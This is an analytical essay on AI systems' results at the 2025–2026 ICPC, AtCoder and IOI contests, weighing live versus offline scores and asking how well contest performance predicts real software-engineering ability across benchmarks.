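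An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, starting 10 minutes after the human teams. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. These included problem C, which no human team solved. The system failed on two problems that human teams solved.

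Lin and Cheng say that the system would have ranked second among the university teams. That ranking would stand even if the system's total of 677 minutes were somewhat too low. If the time was counted from the system's own start, 10 minutes after the teams', counting from the teams' start would add 10 minutes for each of the ten problems, for a total of 777. Even if that total also left out as many as 16 rejected submissions, the system would still have finished ahead of Tokyo.

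The ICPC organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted. Lin and Cheng note that this review didn't cover the system, the process or the underlying model. The confirmation is therefore good evidence of how many problems the system solved, but only Google can vouch for how it solved them.

Lin and Cheng also mention internal studies in which a similar version reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 finals. These results agree with the live result, but they are weaker evidence because solutions to those problems were already public.

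The 2026 ICPC finals can't yet add to this record. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists the event for 4–9 April 2027.

### AtCoder, July 2026

OpenAI played an exhibition match against 12 human finalists in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, which it also sponsored. The seven-hour contest had five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest.

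OpenAI had tested the system on earlier AtCoder contests, which allows a comparison of its offline and live performance. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at the company, said the system had usually solved every problem in less than an hour. In the live contest, it solved problems A, B and C about as quickly. After two hours, it had made several failed attempts at D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later.

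The offline tests accurately predicted how many problems the system would solve but not how long it would take. In a two-hour contest, it would have solved three problems instead of five. It would still have been ahead, because no finalist had solved more than one by then.

Minaiev attributed this to D and E being much harder than the AtCoder problems OpenAI had tried until then. That is plausible, although the system may also have found some of the older problems easier because it had seen their solutions in training. The human results don't settle the matter, because problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for the system. No finalist solved C or E, yet the system solved C quickly and took hours over D.

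### The IOI, August 2026

Nvidia ran its system during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public. Ficek and colleagues report that it used the contest's submission platform and kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant and 361.12 for the gold cut-off. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant at an IOI.

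Ficek and colleagues call the run an unofficial benchmark, unsupervised by the IOI. The system wasn't an official contestant, so its score isn't in the official rankings. If the dates are right, the system probably hadn't seen the problems before. We have only their report as evidence that it kept to the time limit, had no internet access and made a single attempt.

The team changed its usual method for the contest. In the first four rounds, the system generated 200 programs per problem and submitted ten, as usual. In the fifth, it generated 1,000 and chose the last ten submissions by running the programs on 100 generated inputs and ranking them with a scoring script that the model wrote. The team made this change because it thought another ordinary round would probably add little, and it had only one chance.

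Five retrospective runs of the standard method provide the most direct comparison between offline and live performance. They averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was 13.68 points above this average and within the range.

The difference is too small to show that the special preparation helped. Five results from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 50.8 points between the highest and lowest suggests a standard deviation of roughly 22. The live score was only about 0.6 standard deviations above the average. Ficek and colleagues describe the difference as consistent with a benefit from their changes, but it is equally consistent with luck.

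The offline and live results agree on the medal, since even the lowest of the five runs was 134 points above the gold cut-off. The live run also beat the best contestant by 37 points, but the lowest offline run fell 3 points short of that contestant's score.

The system's earlier results on the 2025 IOI also predicted the medal correctly. The standard method had averaged 502.0 points there, 64 above the gold cut-off. On the 2026 problems, which couldn't have been in its training data, it scored 161 points above the cut-off. If contamination had produced most of the 2025 score, we would expect the lead to have shrunk. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have changed between the two tests and the contestants may have found the 2026 tasks unusually difficult.

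Systems tested later on the 2026 problems have done even better. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* and the two leading models in Vals AI's benchmark all have perfect scores. These are 65 points higher than the score from Nvidia's live run, but the systems are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much retrospective testing inflates results. Vals AI's conditions were also harder in one respect, since the models had to settle on one program per problem without seeing any verdicts.

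### Are equal rules enough?

Nvidia's system used up to 760 GB300 processors at once, while each IOI contestant works at one computer. This difference undermines the comparison if a fair contest requires equal computing power.

One view is that a system has earned its score if it follows the same limits on time, submissions and outside help as the human contestants. A contest ranks entrants by the programs they produce within those limits and doesn't adjust for other advantages. Contestants with years of expert coaching compete for the same medals as those who taught themselves. Ficek and colleagues rely on this view when they say that their system outscored the top contestant under the same constraints.

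The opposing view is that the IOI has no limit on parallel work because a person can't do much of it. Nvidia's system could generate up to 1,800 programs for each of six problems, or 10,800 programs in ten hours, which is one every 3.3 seconds. A five-hour session limits how much work a person can do, but a system with enough processors can do weeks of work in that time.

On the 2025 problems, the model wrote about 84,000 tokens per program, and the faster version produced 737 tokens per second on each processor. At those rates, 10,800 programs take about 340 processor-hours, or about 34 processors running for the full ten hours of the contest. This rough estimate leaves out the tests and scoring scripts, but it suggests that the system needed 760 processors only for short bursts, if at all, so the peak number is a poor measure of the resources used.

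*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives more useful figures for Nvidia's mathematics system. The system found all six proofs it submitted within about 707 million tokens and 1,464 processor-hours. Readers can estimate the cost from these totals and compare it with that of other systems, though there is no obvious way to convert processor-hours into hours of human thought.

Ficek and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that the result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits and isn't "an equal-resource comparison with human contestants".

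## From contest results to programming ability

A gold medal won live under the contest's own rules is strong evidence that a system can solve contest problems. Most people care about the medal because they expect such a system to be good at other kinds of programming too, but that expectation needs separate evidence.

### What contests leave out

*LiveCodeBench Pro* discusses AtCoder's problem Substring 2, which gives two strings of zeros and ones. The task is to find the smallest number of digits to change in the shorter string so that it appears somewhere in the longer one. The strings can have a million digits, and the program must finish in three seconds. The problem statement is short and exact, and every input has one right answer. The hard part is finding a fast enough algorithm. Trying every position could take 250 billion comparisons, so a contestant has to see that a fast Fourier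 transform can count the mismatches for all positions at once.

Software developers rarely get tasks as clearly specified and self-contained as contest problems. They change large programs that other people wrote, work out what a customer meant by a vague request, keep the result running for years and protect it from attackers. Contests test none of this, and a contestant's program needs no further work once the judge accepts it.

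Benchmarks built from software work cover some of what contests leave out. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues for agents to fix. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) gives an agent a non-technical description of a web application, less than a page long, and up to five hours to build it. A second AI agent then clicks through the finished application to run 20 to 60 tests.

Like contests, these benchmarks measure only part of programming ability. Snorkel AI, a data company, points out that SWE-bench starts from a frozen copy of a project, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier design choices. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) warns that even a benchmark of "software development capability" may only test whether an agent can turn an issue description into a code change.

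### Why a medal predicts more about a person

Pan and colleagues describe how technology companies recruit contest medallists and how some have run their own contests, such as Google Code Jam. They don't report how well medallists do at work, but recruiting them makes sense because winning a medal usually takes years of training, during which a person also learns to debug, plan and persist. The reasoning ability that helps in a contest should also help in other programming.

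A simple model shows why this might work less well for AI. Suppose a contest score is g + s and a score for software work is g + t, where g is a shared ability and s and t are independent skills specific to each task. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\rho=\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\sqrt{\bigl(\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(s)\bigr)\bigl(\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(t)\bigr)}}$$

If g has a variance of 4 among people and s and t each have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.80. Suppose AI developers differ much more than people do in how hard they train for contests, so that s has a variance of 5. The correlation drops to 0.60, although the shared ability matters as much as before.

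People also train for contests, but Ficek and colleagues trained their smaller model on 1.2 million worked solutions, far more than a student could read.

The tasks that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. We can assume that a human medallist has certain basic skills because people normally learn them first, but we need to test a model for them.

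### What olympiad medallists found in 2025

*LiveCodeBench Pro* examined the abilities behind the contest scores of early 2025. It collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, and a team that included olympiad medallists labelled each one by topic and by the kind of thinking it needs. "Knowledge-heavy" problems need a known technique and often a long program. "Logic-heavy" problems need a careful derivation. "Observation-heavy" problems become short and easy once the contestant spots the right idea. In one of these, a game of repainting coloured cells, the contestant can work out small cases by brute force and notice that the results eventually repeat every 34 cells.

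The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had these pass@1 scores without tools:

| Difficulty | Codeforces rating of problem | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 2,000 | 83.1% |
| Medium | 2,001 to 3,000 | 53.5% |
| Hard | Above 3,000 | 0.0% |

All the medium scores in the benchmark's table are multiples of 1/71, so they probably come from 71 problems. If so, o4-mini-high solved 38 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for its solve rate is 42% to 65%.

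The model's overall rating was 2,116, but its results varied widely by topic. It rated above 2,400, the grandmaster level, in combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment tree (a data structure) problems. On interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge, its rating was about 1,500. Most models rated below 1,500 on observation-heavy topics such as game theory.

Some of this weakness was due to unreliability. With ten attempts instead of one, o4-mini's rating at medium effort rose from 1,793 to 2,334. Game theory was among the five topics that improved most, because a model can guess a pattern and submit it to the judge to check.

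The medallists also examined 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model's submissions had 34 more errors in the algorithm than the people's did, but 25 fewer in coding the algorithm's logic. They also failed the sample tests in the problem statement 45 more times, which is unsurprising since the model couldn't run its programs before submitting them. The medallists examined only failures, so these counts compare the causes of failure, not its frequency.

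*LiveCodeBench Pro* concluded that high scores came largely from precise coding and the use of tools, rather than better reasoning. For o3-mini, the failed submissions support the claim about coding. The claim about tools is less certain. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributed most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to the tools, but called this a conjecture.

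Current models do much better. In tests by Ficek and colleagues in 2026, GLM-5.2 had a pass@1 of 83.8% on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, and their own 30-billion-parameter model had 71.6%. They don't split these scores by difficulty, so we can't tell how many hard problems the models solved. Yang and colleagues split Nemotron-Cascade 2's results by difficulty for problems from the second quarter of 2025. It solved 87.0% of the easy problems and 27.6% of the medium ones, or 36.8% of the medium ones when it could run code.

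The score of zero on hard problems is best read as a result for early-2025 models working without tools. Within months, OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC finals.

### Devising an algorithm and coding it

A failed program doesn't show whether the model lacked a good algorithm or had one and coded it badly. In January 2026, Hadhoud and colleagues separated the two causes, using the same 83 problems as in their comparison of prompts. The problems came from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025, including regional ICPC events and exams from a programming course in Singapore. Each problem had its full official tests and an editorial, an explanation of the solution written by the problem's setter or a tester.

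Besides the two prompts, which asked for a program directly or after the model had written its own editorial, there was a third condition in which the model received the expert's editorial:

| Share of problems solved | Problem only | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Average, hardest third | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
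| GPT-5, hardest third | 37.9% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

GPT-5 failed 27 problems on its own and about half as many, 14, when the expert's editorial gave it the method. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to implementation, the step of turning a correct plan into a correct and fast program.

DeepSeek-R1 solved two more problems with its own editorials than with the experts', so its score with expert editorials isn't a true upper limit. Experts write editorials for trained contestants and may skip steps that a model still has to work out. Some of the failures that remain with expert editorials could come from misunderstanding the method, and with one attempt per problem, a few must be bad luck.

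An IOI medallist checked 22 of the editorials written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found only one with a serious error in its description of the task. In that editorial, DeepSeek-R1 had added a condition that wasn't in the problem and that ruled out valid solutions.

These results and those of *LiveCodeBench Pro* can both be true. *LiveCodeBench Pro* found that coding was the model's strength compared with people of similar rating. Hadhoud and colleagues measured how often models fail when they already have a method, and a model can still fail often this way even if it makes fewer coding mistakes than those people.

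The expert editorials also raised some models' virtual rank percentiles, which ignore time penalties, by up to about 0.4, but only a few exceeded 0.8. Those ranks overstate the models' ability relative to the human teams, who had to find the methods themselves.

The expert-editorial score may be more relevant to everyday usefulness than the ordinary score, because developers more often implement a known method than invent a new algorithm. But the programs in this experiment were short and had exact specifications.

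### Do contest and software scores agree?

Vals AI tests many of the same models on the IOI, on building web applications and, until it retired the benchmark, on SWE-bench Verified. Some models do very differently on the three:

| Model | IOI | Vibe Code Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.6% | 74.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 88.4% | 97.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52.5% | 30.8% | 92.0% |
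| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 51.6% | 82.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 47.3% | 90.4% | Not tested |

GPT-5.6 Terra scores 40 points higher than Claude Haiku 5.5 on the IOI but 16 points lower on web applications. Someone who chose between them by contest score would pick the worse one for building a website.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two leaderboards rank the models identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For the 46 models on both the IOI and Vibe Code Bench leaderboards in November 2026, it is 0.58. The same three models take the last three places on both, and without them the correlation is 0.48. For the 22 models with scores on both the IOI and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the correlation is 0.43, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.7.

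Contest scores can therefore help predict software scores, but not well enough to choose between two good models. The two software benchmarks also rank the same 22 models somewhat differently, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. *ViBench* (2026), whose tasks involve building whole applications, likewise found that some open models with competitive SWE-bench scores failed completely on up to 40% of its tasks.

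Differences between harnesses add to the disagreement among the three benchmarks. GPT 5.5 scores 69.9% on Vibe Code Bench in one harness and 58.2% in another, and Vals AI uses a different harness for each benchmark.

Other comparisons find closer agreement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks of many kinds and found a median of 0.73. It reports 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 across categories, although its method note reverses these two figures. Epoch warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates such correlations. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both makes the tests appear to agree.

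Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that models have a shared ability like the g in the formula above. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

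In Epoch's data, a single dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models that work well as agents from those that are good at advanced mathematics and vision. The models at the agent end were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one earlier study found three dimensions and another found only one.

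The distinction affects what we can infer from a medal claim. In the deep world, higher contest scores would be evidence that the model had improved at every kind of programming, but in the contingent world they could just mean that the developer had trained it on more contest problems.

### Evidence that contest skill carries over

The best evidence for transfer comes from general-purpose models that also do well in contests. GPT-5, which the public could use for ordinary work, solved nearly all the 2025 ICPC problems, and OpenAI said it hadn't trained any of its models specifically for that contest. The result therefore probably didn't come from a system built only for contests. But the models' general training may still have included contest problems, and a model can be good at both contests and software work because its developer trained it for both.

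AI agents also rewrote very large amounts of code in 2026, which shows that they can handle far more code than any contest involves. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a benchmark called MirrorCode around a similar task. Agents can work for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

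Rebuilding an existing program is a large task, but it resembles a contest problem because the original program defines exactly what the new one should do, and a computer can compare their outputs. Success is strong evidence that agents can manage large amounts of code, but weaker evidence that they can cope with unclear requirements.

### Evidence that contest scores can rise alone

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They compare Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size:

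| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 (out of 600) | 439.28 | 348.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 69.2% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 21.1% | 40.5% |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a gold-level IOI score and does much better than the other model on contest problems, but its resolution rate on real software issues is 19 percentage points lower. It also scores about half as high on Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model needs more reinforcement learning on agent tasks and better pretraining on knowledge. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how common such reversals are, but it shows that a model can have a gold-level score and still be mediocre at software engineering.

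Ficek and colleagues show that much of a contest score can come from preparation. Training on contest problems raised their smaller model's score on the 2025 IOI from 130 points to 291, and the GenCorrect harness raised it to 468. The harness added slightly more points than the training, but it relies on subtask scores, which a developer fixing a bug wouldn't have.

The training also improved the model's results on other contests. Its pass@1 rose from 16.9% to 51.0% on the 2025 ICPC problems and from 17.6% to 71.6% on *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Ficek and colleagues report no software-engineering scores and warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

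Pan and colleagues go further and say that higher Codeforces ratings rarely bring direct benefits in real software development. They cite earlier work for this claim and didn't test it in their own study, which examined how people in competitive programming respond to AI. On the leaderboards above, models with higher contest scores tend to be better at software tasks, which suggests a milder conclusion.

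### When every problem is solved

A contest can't rank two systems that both get full marks, as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra did on Vals AI's 18 IOI problems. Either could be considerably better on harder problems. Even for similar problems, the 95% Wilson interval for the share each system would fully solve is 82% to 100%.

Suppose one system fails 5% of such problems and another fails only 0.5%. The chance that both get full marks on 18 problems is

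$$0.95^{18}\times 0.995^{18}\approx 0.36$$

so more than a third of the time, the benchmark would show a tie between two systems whose failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

Medals stop separating systems even sooner. At the 2026 IOI, 361.12 points and 600 points were both gold.

Benchmarks can also lose their value before any model reaches 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the first and seventh models scored 97.0% and 95.0%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so if the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, and the order could easily be due to chance. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), the first seven models are within 2.3 points of each other. Faulty tests may also keep a perfect system below 100%, in which case the last few points depend as much on flaws in the tests as on the models' ability.

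Systems with perfect scores can still differ in cost and speed. Gemini 4 Argon took about 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem on the IOI benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra took 32 minutes and $6.50. These figures can help someone choose between them for similar problems, but a harder test is needed to find out which can solve more difficult ones.
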